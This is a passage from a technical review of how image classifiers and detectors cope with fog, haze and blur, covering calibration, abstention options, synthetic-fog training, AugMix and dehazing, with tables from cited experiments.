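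Temperature scaling works well on clear pictures, where it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 in Hekler and colleagues' tests. But ConvNeXt and the other newer classifiers start out underconfident, so the fitted T is below 1 and raises their confidence. On degraded pictures, their confidence is already too high relative to accuracy, or becomes so as the degradation increases, and the same T worsens their calibration. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three more elaborate corrections also worsened its calibration at these severities.

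The correction had almost no effect on the satellite networks under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clear pictures from each data set. At cloud severity 3, the correction raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite pictures and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.

Fitting T on foggy pictures instead would not give one value that works everywhere, because the correction would have to depend on how degraded each picture is. Take Qwen3-VL-2B as an example, and suppose that the three options it doesn't choose share the remaining probability equally. A confidence of 0.82 on a blank picture then means that the top score leads the others by ln(0.82/0.06) = 2.6, and a confidence of 0.99 in light fog means a lead of 5.7. Reducing the blank-picture confidence to 0.30, close to the model's accuracy there, requires a T of about 10. With that T, confidence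 in light fog drops to 0.37, although 97 percent of the answers are correct.

Lehmann and colleagues tried two other approaches. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained final layers reduced overconfidence somewhat at cloud severity 3, but for one network, Prithvi, it increased the ECE at severity 5. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108.

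When fog is rare, a model's overconfidence in fog is easy to miss. Suppose that its high-confidence answers are right 99 percent of the time on clear pictures and 45 percent of the time in dense fog, and that 1 percent of those answers come from dense fog. Overall, 98.5 percent of them are right, so a calibration test on all the pictures together would find almost nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the tester has to compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for foggy pictures alone.

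### An option to decline

In the experiments above, confidence scores only compare the available classes with each other. Fauzan and Surya repeated their questions with an extra option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The table compares how often two of the models chose each of these options with how often they were wrong when they had to name an object.

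| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B: wrong | "Too unclear" | "I don't know" | InternVL3.5-2B: wrong | "Too unclear" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 3% | 8% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% | 23% | 7% |
| 15.6 m | 26% | 44% | 19% | 33% | 59% | 34% |
| 7.8 m | 62% | 85% | 53% | 69% | 97% | 85% |
| 1.95 m | 75% | 93% | 64% | 76% | 100% | 99% |

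The option that names the unclear image works far better than confidence does. For the four confident models, abstention reaches its half-way point at the same visibility as accuracy does, or slightly earlier. Qwen3-VL-2B chooses this option 85 percent of the time on blank pictures. Without the option, its average confidence on the same pictures is 0.82. The model therefore does respond when there is nothing to see, but four probabilities that must add up to one can't show this.

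The option to decline has a drawback in moderate fog. At 31.3 m, Qwen3-VL-2B declines 18 percent of the questions but would have got only 8 percent wrong, so at least 10 percent of all questions are ones it declined but could have answered correctly. How much this matters depends on what happens to the declined pictures. Having a person check them takes little work if there are few of them.

The result with "I don't know" depends on the model. Gemma-4 abstains about as often as with the other wording, and InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B reach similar rates in slightly thicker fog. Qwen3-VL-2B still names an object in more than a third of cases at 1.95 m, where it can no longer recognise anything. SmolVLM2, which has the lowest confidence, is useless here because it labels 96 percent of the clear pictures too unclear. An engineer would have to test the chosen wording on the specific model.

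The extra option hardly helps on yes-or-no questions. At 7.8 m, the four confident models chose "too unclear" for 1 to 10 percent of the questions and almost never chose "I don't know". Nearly all of their other answers were "no", with an average confidence of at least 0.89.

Those answers are defensible. If the red box contains only grey, someone who takes "Is the object inside the red box a bus?" to be about what is visible could reasonably reply "no". Fauzan and Surya therefore conclude that the yes-or-no task measures whether the model treats the object as visible, and that naming the object is the better test of confidence.

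## Does adding synthetic haze and blur to the training data solve the problem?

Adding synthetic haze and blur to the training data solves much of the problem when the test pictures have the same kind of degradation, but less of it when they don't. An engineer with many clear pictures and a handful of foggy ones could also give the foggy ones more weight in training, or alter the clear ones in many random ways other than adding fog, in the hope of making the network more robust in general.

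### More weight for the few real pictures

Multiplying the loss on each foggy picture by a weight w has the same average effect as showing that picture w times as often. A share p of foggy pictures then counts as much as a share

p′ = w·p / (1 − p + w·p)

If foggy pictures make up p = 0.1 percent of the training data and each gets a weight of w = 100, their weighted share p′ is 9 percent. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, a similar share, 10 percent, was enough for blur, but it consisted of 4,500 different pictures. Reweighting adds no pictures, so ImageNet would still have only 1.3 foggy pictures per class.

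In a large network, the weight may also lose its effect as training goes on. Take a classifier with two classes, and let L be the lead of the right class, meaning its score minus the other score. The probability of the right class is 1/(1 + exp(−L)), and once the lead is large, the loss on the picture is about exp(−L). With a weight w it becomes

w·exp(−L) = exp(−(L − ln w))

Weighting a picture by 100 therefore acts like reducing its lead by ln 100, or about 4.6. This has a strong effect early in training, when leads are near zero. But a network large enough to fit every training picture can keep raising its leads on both clear and foggy pictures. When they reach 50, a difference of 4.6 hardly affects the boundary between classes. The weight matters more if training stops early, the network is too small to fit every picture, or a penalty keeps the scores low.

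This fits Van Horn and Perona's experiment with birds, where showing the rare species more often did not improve accuracy on them. One result on real haze suggests otherwise. When Pei and colleagues added 2,000 clear photographs to their 2,000 real hazy training photographs, accuracy on hazy test pictures dropped from 81.2 to 76.7 percent for VGG-16 and from 75.4 to 68.1 percent for AlexNet. The number of hazy pictures had not changed, so their smaller share may have caused the drop, and giving them more weight in training might reverse some of it. But the clear photographs showed different scenes, which could have taught the networks clues that don't work in haze.

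### Several strengths of haze and blur

Adding synthetic fog produces new labelled images, which reweighting the existing ones can't do. The engineer still has to choose how dense to make the fog, usually without knowing how dense the real fog will be when the system is used.

Pei and colleagues trained VGG-16 on Caltech-256 pictures with one haze level at a time, and then on the clear pictures and all six haze levels together.

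| Training pictures | Clear | β = 1.5 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 81.0% | 74.6% | 54.0% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| β = 3 only | 76.7% | 77.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Same level as the test | 81.0% | 78.6% | 75.3% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| All levels mixed | 79.7% | 78.6% | 76.4% | 73.7% | 69.2% |

Training on the mixed set did as well as or slightly better than matched training at every haze level, so there was no need to know the density in advance. Training at β = 3 alone stayed within 2.4 points of matched training at all six haze levels.

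A single strength of motion blur prepares a network less well for other strengths.

| Training pictures | Clear | 15 pixels | 25 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 81.0% | 45.1% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| 25 pixels only | 60.0% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 47.3% |
| Same level as the test | 81.0% | 72.6% | 66.9% | 59.0% |
| All levels mixed | 76.2% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 61.3% |

The network trained on 25-pixel blur falls 12 points short of matched training at 40 pixels and 21 points short on clear pictures. One likely reason blur differs from haze is that a single density of haze already produces many levels of contrast, because near objects keep more contrast than distant ones. A 25-pixel blur smears the whole picture by the same amount. Mixing strengths is therefore more important for blur than for haze.

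More recent experiments with detectors also favour mixing fog densities. *FogDrive* reports that, in simulated driving scenes, training on several densities gave better detection than training on one. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that a detector trained on mixed densities needed 25 percent less data to reach about the same performance. Both results come from tests in synthetic fog.

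### From one kind of blur to another

Real blur varies in shape as well as strength. Vasiljevic and colleagues took a VGG-16 pretrained on sharp ImageNet pictures and trained it for three more passes through the data, using different mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. To simulate camera shake, they generated 10,000 random wobbly paths, with separate ones for testing. The table gives the share of test pictures whose correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

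| Test pictures | No blur training | Sharp and defocus, radius 4 | Sharp and defocus, radii 2 to 8 | Defocus, radius 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
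| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Training on defocus blur at four radii recovered 87 percent of the accuracy lost at radius 8. It also recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy lost to camera shake, which was not in the training data. Training on camera shake instead recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to defocus.

Training on defocus blur slightly reduced accuracy on images with straight horizontal motion blur, from 83.3 to 80.7 percent. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the different directions in which the two blurs remove detail. The network may have learned to handle images that are equally sharp or equally blurred in every direction, whereas horizontal motion blurs an image in only one. Camera shake follows random paths, some of them nearly straight, which would explain why training on it helped with horizontal motion.

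The network trained only on heavily blurred pictures classified just 16.1 percent of sharp ones correctly. Training only on dense haze does less harm to accuracy on clear pictures. Pei and colleagues' VGG-16 still classified 72.9 percent of them correctly after training at β = 5. Haze makes fine patterns fainter, but a wide blur removes them, so a network trained only on blurred pictures has had no fine detail to learn from. The training set should therefore include sharp pictures as well as blurred ones.

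Vasiljevic and colleagues also gave the network a sharp and a blurred version of one picture and compared which filters responded to each. After training on blur, the responses to the two versions still differed strongly in the early layers and became similar only in the last layers. If that picture is typical, the network learns to link two different sets of early responses to the same object, rather than to restore the missing detail. After this training, the network was also more confident on blurred pictures, by about as much as its accuracy justified.

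Training transfers less well between other distortions than between types of blur. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one distortion could outperform people on it and still fail on another. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help even with a similar-looking kind of noise. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) still cites this as the main weakness of training on distorted images.

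### Starting with blurred pictures

The title of that work refers to the idea that a network should learn as a baby does. Newborns have blurred vision that sharpens over months, and Vogelsang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the early blur helps people learn to recognise whole faces. Their evidence came partly from a network that was better at recognising faces at many levels of blur when it was trained on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later.

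Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a control. The original network trained on strongly blurred faces (σ = 4) for 250 passes, then on sharp ones for another 250. The control trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces throughout, for the same number of steps, and was more accurate averaged over all levels of blur. The blur-first network had therefore outperformed one trained only on sharp faces because it saw blurred pictures at all, not because it saw them first.

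In a test more favourable to the idea, Katzhendler and Weinshall gave one network 250 passes of blurred faces followed by 500 passes of the mixture, and gave another only the 500 passes of the mixture. The first was less accurate at every blur level, even though it trained for 50% longer. They suspect that the early blurred phase leaves the network at a poor starting point for the rest of its training. They ran each version three times, only on faces and with a network design from 2012.

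*Mimicking Human Visual Development* nevertheless reports that networks become more robust to distortions when training moves from blurred to sharp pictures. This is compatible with the 2019 experiment if the comparison is with networks trained only on sharp pictures, because the blur-first network in that experiment also did better than such a network on blurred faces. An engineer who can include blurred pictures throughout training would need evidence that blur-first training works better than that mixture, and the 2019 experiment suggests that it doesn't.

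### AugMix and other general augmentation

If training on one distortion prepares a network mainly for that distortion, very varied training pictures might prepare it for more. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) names AugMix as one of the methods built on this idea. AugMix alters each training picture in four steps:

1. Make three copies of the picture.
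2. Put each copy through a chain of one to three simple operations, chosen at random, such as a rotation, a shift, a shear or a cut in the number of brightness levels.
3. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to one.
4. Average the outcome with the original picture, again using a random weight.

If x is the picture, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains, and w₁, w₂, w₃ and m are the random weights, then

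x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x))

The averaging keeps the result recognisable even when one chain has mangled its copy. The network then classifies the original and two altered versions, and training adds a penalty if the three sets of probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ differ from their average M:

penalty = (1/3) · Σ_i Σ_k p_ik · ln(p_ik / M_k)

Here i runs over the three versions and k over the classes. The penalty is zero only if the network gives all three versions the same probabilities, so it discourages answers that depend on the alterations.

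AugMix excludes operations that ImageNet-C tests, such as changes of contrast and brightness, but it unintentionally gives some pictures a slight, crude form of motion blur because it can average a picture with a shifted copy. When the two are averaged equally, stripes perpendicular to the shift keep a fraction |cos(π·f·d)| of their contrast, where d is the shift in pixels and f is the stripes' frequency in cycles per pixel. For a ten-pixel shift, they keep 81 percent of their contrast at f = 0.02 and none at f = 0.05.

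Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that an augmentation reduces errors most on corruptions that resemble it, as measured by a network's features, and argued that this resemblance explains much of the benefit. General augmentation can still help, since AugMix combined with DeepAugment also reduced errors on real blurry photographs. But a good average on ImageNet-C guarantees little about performance on a degradation that none of the altered pictures resemble, and dense fog may be one.

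In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) trained classifiers on 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on the same classes in ImageNet-C. In fog, ordinary training reached 8.7 percent accuracy, AugMix reached 29.1 percent, and their own method, which adds fog that a generator has learned to imitate, reached 24.6 percent. But their AugMix classifiers scored between 0.6 and 1.1 percent on snow, contrast and brightness, below the 2 percent expected from guessing among 50 classes. Something evidently went wrong in those runs, which makes the fog comparison less trustworthy too.

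Later methods use a wider range of alterations. PRIME, developed in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), mixes random changes to a picture's frequencies, geometry and colours. A random frequency filter can act as a blur, so blur is not really new to models trained with this method either. Modas found that the mixing step matters and that models lose some ordinary accuracy as they gain robustness.

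Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added AI-generated pictures to the training data and repainted some of them in the style of other images. Repainting made the pictures less realistic, as measured by Fréchet inception distance, but more useful for training. Their best classifiers reached 93.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9 percent on CIFAR-100-C and 50.9 percent on TinyImageNet-C, which they report as records. These figures are averages over all corruptions on small pictures, so they don't show how much the method helps in fog. The method also combined well with some standard augmentations but not with others.

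### From mild to strong haze

A general method needs no foggy pictures, while synthetic fog needs a formula and a distance for every pixel. The generator that Robey and colleagues used is a compromise. It learns to imitate a degradation from two sets of unlabelled pictures, one clear and one degraded, that needn't show the same scenes. It can then produce many degraded versions of one clear picture by varying a set of random numbers, δ.

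One experiment tested whether mild haze can prepare a classifier for strong haze, using CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign pictures graded by severity from 0 (clear) to 5. The generator learned from pictures at levels 0 and 2. For each batch of labelled clear pictures, the training procedure drew ten random sets of δ, produced ten hazy versions of the batch and kept the one with the highest loss. It then trained the classifier on that version and the clear pictures together.

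The two comparison classifiers had an advantage because they trained on labelled level-2 pictures. One used ordinary training, and the other used adversarial training, which changes each picture's pixels slightly to raise the loss as much as possible.

| Training | Haze level 3 | Haze level 4 | Haze level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labelled level-2 haze | 55.2% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, with labelled level-2 haze | 83.8% | 63.1% | 53.4% |
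| Generated haze, hardest of ten | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.1% |

Training with generated haze beats ordinary training by 23 points at level 5. In snow, rain and loss of colour, the gain at that level is 8 to 11 points. Choosing the hardest of ten versions probably pushes the training pictures towards the densest haze the generator can produce, which would explain why the advantage over adversarial training grows as the haze thickens.

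The size of the gain in haze is somewhat suspect, though. The ordinary classifier scores only 55.2 percent at level 3, just one level above the haze it trained on, and only slightly less at higher levels. By contrast, Pei and colleagues' VGG-16, trained at β = 1.5, scored 78.6 percent at that level and 73.5 percent in haze twice as dense. The ordinary traffic-sign classifier may never have learned to handle haze properly, and its score at level 2, where it trained, would show whether it had. Robey and colleagues' comparison also changes two things at once, the source of the haze and the choice of the hardest version, so it doesn't show which of them helps.

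### Ten fog densities and a drone detector

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) shows at what density training on synthetic fog almost stops helping, although it tests a detector instead of a classifier. Using videos from ground cameras that watch for drones, it compares a YOLOv5m detector trained on clear frames with another trained on equal numbers of clear and synthetically foggy frames. The foggy training frames covered the same ten densities as the test.

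They had no distances for these videos, so they used a stand-in:

d = √1920 − 0.04·ρ

The number 1920 is the width of a frame in pixels, and ρ is a pixel's distance from its centre. The fog is therefore thickest in the middle, where most of the drones are, and thins towards the corners. At the centre d = 43.8, so by the haze equation the contrast left there is exp(−43.8·β). The score in the table, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes.

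| β | Contrast left at the centre | 8-bit steps between black and white | Trained on clear | Trained on clear and fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 255 | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 29 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 12 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 2% | 5 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | about 1 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0 or 1 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

At β = 0.09, training on fog raises the score from 0.088 to 0.408. This recovers two-thirds of what the clear-trained detector had lost, about the same fraction that matched training recovered for Pei and colleagues' classifiers. At β = 0.14, training on fog recovers only 13 percent of the loss, because black and white at the centre of the image differ by at most one brightness step, leaving almost no contrast to learn from. The difference is still about three steps for a drone 300 pixels from the centre, and the remaining score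 probably comes mostly from drones away from the centre.

The clear-trained detector does badly long before this point. At β = 0.05, with 29 steps still available, it has lost a third of its score, while the fog-trained detector has lost only 4 percent of its own. The main cause of failure is therefore a lack of suitable training in light and moderate fog, and a lack of information in the densest fog.

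The fog-trained detector also did better when Levy Birkental and colleagues made the synthetic fog darker or brighter than in training, so it had not just memorised one shade of grey. But the fog in every test frame came from the same formula, with the same thick patch in the middle. A network can learn this pattern, which real fog doesn't have, so these scores are best read as an upper estimate of what the training would achieve outdoors.

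### The cost on clear pictures

The drone detector paid for its robustness with a drop from 0.567 to 0.515 on clear frames. Whether such a price is worth paying depends on how often the degradation occurs. If training lowers accuracy on clear pictures by a and raises it on degraded ones by b, average accuracy improves only if the degraded share in use is greater than

a / (a + b)

The table applies this to the experiments above. The last row comes from a test in which Vasiljevic and colleagues had a network classify every pixel and scored the results by intersection over union.

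| Task | Pictures added to training | Score on clear pictures | Score on degraded pictures | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right class in top five | Defocus, radii 2 to 8 | 90.9 → 90.6% | 61.0 → 87.0% (radius 8) | 1% |
| 20 classes, real haze | Real hazy photographs | 98.0 → 97.7% | 62.3 → 76.7% | 2% |
| Caltech-256, haze | Six levels | 81.0 → 79.7% | 33.0 → 69.2% (β = 5) | 3% |
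| Caltech-256, motion blur | Six levels | 81.0 → 76.2% | 11.2 → 61.3% (40 pixels) | 9% |
| Drone detection | Ten fog densities | 0.567 → 0.515 | 0.088 → 0.408 (β = 0.09) | 14% |
| Labelling every pixel | Defocus | 70.0 → 68.2% | 23.1 → 43.0% (radius 8) | 8% |

If only one picture in a thousand is foggy or blurred, all of these networks would be slightly less accurate on average after the extra training. But average accuracy is often the wrong goal. Levy Birkental and colleagues argue that an airport that needs to see drones in fog may accept a few more errors on clear days. The break-even share is higher when the degradation is mild. On Caltech-256, it is 25 percent for haze at β = 1.5, where the mixed training gains only four points.

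The loss of accuracy from training on hazy or blurred pictures varies. The ImageNet network lost almost none, although four-fifths of its extra training pictures were blurred. It had about 1.2 million different photographs, whereas Caltech-256 provided 60 per class. Its score also counted a picture as correct if any of five answers was right, which hides small losses. Pei and colleagues kept all the clear pictures in their mixed sets, so a shortage of clear pictures can't explain the five points lost to motion-blur training. Either the blurred copies took up capacity the network needed for clear pictures, or the network made fewer passes over each clear picture.

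Tasks that depend on precise edges seem to lose more accuracy. The drone detector's loss on clear frames appears to come about equally from false alarms and missed drones, since precision (the share of detections that are correct) fell from 0.971 to 0.946 and recall from 0.919 to 0.896. Levy Birkental and colleagues, who report these figures, attribute the loss to false alarms rather than missed drones.

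### From synthetic fog to real fog

Nearly all of the gains above were measured on synthetic degradations, and for fog they can disappear on real pictures. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on clear KITTI pictures and on versions with synthetic fog, then tested it on driving pictures taken in real fog. The detector trained on clear pictures did marginally better than both detectors trained on synthetic fog.

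The study suggests that errors in the estimated distances and other simulation artefacts may be the cause. Lighting is probably another difference, because adding fog to an image of a sunny street leaves hard shadows that would not exist in dense fog. *FogDrive* points out that real fog also coincides with changes in traffic and scenery, which no haze equation adds. A detector can learn the look of the simulation, including its errors, without getting better at recognising objects in real fog.

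The training and test pictures in that study came from different datasets, which may have hidden a small benefit of the synthetic fog. But training on real fog may not solve the problem either if all the pictures come from one camera. According to *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), *STEREOFOG* found that networks trained on generic synthetic fog failed on real pictures, and that networks trained on its own real fog also worked poorly with other cameras and scenes. Those networks remove fog from pictures instead of classifying them, and fog removal may be more sensitive to the camera.

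WARLearn, by Levy Birkental and colleagues, trains a detector to produce similar features for a clear picture and its synthetically foggy copy. The detector scored 52.6 percent on the real foggy pictures of RTTS, 2.1 points more than the next-best method. That method was also designed for bad weather, so the difference doesn't measure how much the synthetic fog itself helped.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* recommends training on synthetic fog first, then on real foggy pictures. This is sensible because synthetic fog can cover every class and density, leaving the few real pictures only to correct the simulation's errors. Testing this approach on an image classifier would also take little effort. Two copies of a network could be trained on the same few hundred real foggy photographs, with one copy trained on synthetic fog beforehand. The test pictures would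 need to come from a different camera.

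## Does cleaning the picture or adapting the network help?

A classifier trained on clear pictures cannot always be retrained on foggy or blurred ones. An engineer can instead run a restoration program on each picture before classifying it, or let the network adjust itself to the unlabelled pictures as they come in (test-time adaptation).

### Removing haze

In the haze equation, I = J·t + A·(1 − t), only the photographed brightness I is known at each pixel. A dehazing program estimates the veil A and the transmission t, then solves for the clear brightness J. A single photograph doesn't determine A and t, so the program has to assume something about what clear pictures look like.

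The best-known assumption is the dark channel prior. Nearly every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour, such as a shadow or a red petal with no blue in it. Take the lowest value of I/A over all pixels and colours in a patch. If t is the same across the patch, then

min(I/A) = t·min(J/A) + 1 − t ≈ 1 − t

because min(J/A) is close to zero. If the darkest value in the patch is 60 percent as bright as the veil, t is about 0.4. The program usually takes A from the haziest part of the picture.

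A white bus breaks the assumption, because its side has no dark pixels and so looks like thick haze. If the program uses an estimate t̂ instead of the true t, the restored brightness Ĵ satisfies

Ĵ − A = (t/t̂)·(J − A)

Consider a case where the haze brightness A is 0.8 and the true transmission t is 0.8, but the dehazing method estimates t as 0.4. A bus of brightness 0.7 then comes out at 0.6, with its shading twice as strong as in clear air, so the classifier gets a picture that is neither hazy nor clear.

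Even with a perfect estimate, dividing by a small t amplifies the camera's noise. Programs therefore often set a minimum of about 0.1 for the divisor, which leaves some haze in the densest parts.

Later programs use neural networks. Some, such as MSCNN, learn to estimate t from examples, while others, such as GCANet, produce the clear picture directly.

### Removing blur

Dividing each frequency of a blurred picture by H, the fraction of its contrast that survived, also amplifies noise. A standard remedy, the Wiener filter, multiplies by a different number:

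W = H/(H² + K)

K is the ratio of noise power to picture power at that frequency. The formula applies to symmetric kernels, for which H is a real number. Where H² is much larger than K, filtering is nearly the same as dividing by H. Where H is tiny, W shrinks towards zero, so the filter leaves the pattern out instead of filling the picture with noise.

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 reduces the contrast of stripes five pixels wide to 45 percent of the original, and deblurring with K = 0.01 restores it to 95 percent. Stripes two pixels wide stay below 1 percent even after deblurring. The method also requires the blur kernel, and for a hand-held camera this has to be found by working out the path of the shake from the picture. A wrong kernel leaves ripples along the edges.

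### Can processing add information?

Pei and colleagues, whose study of dehazing comes below, explain its weak results by saying that dehazing adds no new information to the picture. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. If y is the class, x the hazy picture and z the dehazed picture computed from x, then

information(z, y) ≤ information(x, y)

where each side measures how much the picture reveals about the class. The same holds for accuracy. Any rule that classifies dehazed pictures is also a rule for hazy ones, since "dehaze, then apply the rule" starts from the hazy picture. The best possible classifier for hazy pictures is therefore at least as good as the best one for dehazed pictures.

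The theorem is correct, but it compares ideal classifiers. A network trained on clear photographs is far from ideal in haze, since it improves when trained on hazy ones. A restorer can help such a network by making the picture more like the photographs it trained on, without adding any information about this particular object. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, call this benefit trivially expected. They ask a harder question, whether processing can help a classifier trained on pictures with the same degradation as the test pictures.

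They prove that it can, in a simple model with two classes. The examples of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions, and the classifier estimates the two centres from N training examples per class, then picks the nearer centre. Its error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

S is the distance between the clouds relative to their width, and Q(v) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds v. The processing step cuts the number of dimensions from d to k by removing only directions in which the classes don't differ. This leaves the clouds no closer together and gives the classifier fewer useless numbers to estimate.

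| Training examples per class | Error with d = 2,000 | Error after reduction to k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These values follow from the formula with S = 2.25. Processing helps for every finite N, but the gain approaches zero as N grows without limit. The reduction can also be learned from unlabelled examples.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with real networks. They added noise to CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 on the noisy pictures, and compared it with a copy trained and tested on the same pictures after denoising. They had trained the denoiser on 15,000 clean, unlabelled pictures outside the classifier's training set. Denoising reduced errors, with the largest relative gain at intermediate training set sizes. A denoiser trained without any clean pictures gave similar results.

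This matters for rare conditions because training a program to restore images requires no class labels. An engineer can add synthetic haze to any number of clear photographs and train the program to remove it. However, the experiments used noise rather than haze, and errors in the synthetic haze will carry over to a dehazer trained on it.

### Dehazing before classification

Pei and colleagues (2018) tested eight dehazing programs on Caltech-256 with synthetic haze and on Haze-20, their set of real hazy photographs. Six of the programs rely on formulas, including the dark channel prior, and two are neural networks. The classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

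In the densest haze, AlexNet trained on clear pictures reached 21.7 percent accuracy, and dehazing the test pictures with MSCNN raised this to 42.5 percent. Dehazing therefore recovered two-fifths of the accuracy lost to haze, while matched training without dehazing recovered three-fifths. When Pei and colleagues applied the same dehazer to both the training and the test pictures, accuracy stayed close to that of matched training, and some dehazers lowered it. They found the same pattern with real photographs and with training sets that mixed several haze levels.

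Dehazing gives a large gain, 21 points, when the network was trained on clear pictures and can't be retrained on hazy ones. The study's better-known conclusion, that dehazing hardly helps classification, applies when training on hazy pictures is possible.

In *Effects of haze and dehazing on deep learning-based vision models*, Hassan, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested only this second situation for classifiers. They trained new final layers for three pretrained networks on clear Caltech-256 pictures, then tested the networks on pictures with three levels of synthetic haze. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy, which was 62 percent on clear pictures. The last four programs in the table use formulas instead of neural networks.

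| Dehazing program | Light haze | Medium haze | Heavy haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 22% |
| GCANet | 58% | 58% | 53% |
| PFFNet | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| AOD-Net | 57% | 53% | 40% |
| FFANet | 49% | 44% | 28% |
| BCCR | 43% | 39% | 29% |
| FVR | 34% | 36% | 27% |
| CAP | 38% | 41% | 23% |
| DCP (dark channel prior) | 32% | 27% | 18% |

Hassan and colleagues conclude that dehazing brings no substantial improvement and makes performance unpredictable. Their figures support only the point about unpredictability. In heavy haze, GCANet recovers about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, while the dark channel prior lowers accuracy further. In light haze, all four formula-based programs lower accuracy by 4 to 15 points.

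The hazy test set was 3 percent of Caltech-256, or about 920 pictures, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. GCANet's gain is far larger, but it may be smaller in real haze, because dehazing networks are usually trained on synthetic haze and this test used synthetic haze too. ResNet-50 scored only 27 percent on clear pictures, which suggests that its training failed, so its results in haze are best ignored.

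### Dehazing before detection

Whether dehazing helps a detector also depends on the detector's training data. Hassan and colleagues added haze to 300 COCO photographs and found that three of the four neural dehazers improved Faster R-CNN at every haze level. They mostly lowered the score of EfficientDet, the detector least affected by haze. When the detectors had trained on the real hazy pictures of RTTS, none of the four dehazers helped. That test put dehazing at a disadvantage, because the detectors had trained on hazy pictures but were tested on dehazed ones.

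*Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of haze removal in aerial pictures, compares training a detector on clear pictures with training it on dehazed ones for one drone dataset. Two weak dehazers reduced the average precision of the detector trained on clear pictures by 3 to 8 points. The choice of dehazer mattered much less after training on dehazed pictures. In the simulated streets of *FogDrive*, training directly on foggy pictures worked better than removing the fog first.

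*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its program estimates how dense the fog is and chooses a dehazing network to suit, with reported gains of up to 13 points of mean average precision on real foggy pictures. That figure is a best case, but matching the network to the fog is sensible, since Hassan and colleagues' light-haze results show how much dehazing can harm a picture that hardly needs it.

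### Looking good and being recognisable

Most restorers learn to reproduce the clear picture pixel by pixel. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference from the clear picture, in 8-bit steps. Another score, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Pei and colleagues ranked their eight dehazers by these scores and by AlexNet's accuracy after training on pictures from each dehazer. Across haze levels, the rank correlation between accuracy and PSNR ranged from −0.31 to 0.36, and between accuracy and SSIM from −0.52 to 0.69. With only eight dehazers, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures don't show whether the scores are related to accuracy. *FogDrive* found that both scores poorly predict how much a dehazer helps detection.

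Pei and colleagues also picked ten dehazed pictures per class and sorted them by eye into better and worse results. VGG-16 was about equally accurate on both groups.

A natural response is to train the restorer for recognition. If R(x) is the restored picture and q is the probability that a classifier then gives to the right class, the training loss becomes

loss = ‖R(x) − clear picture‖² − λ·ln q

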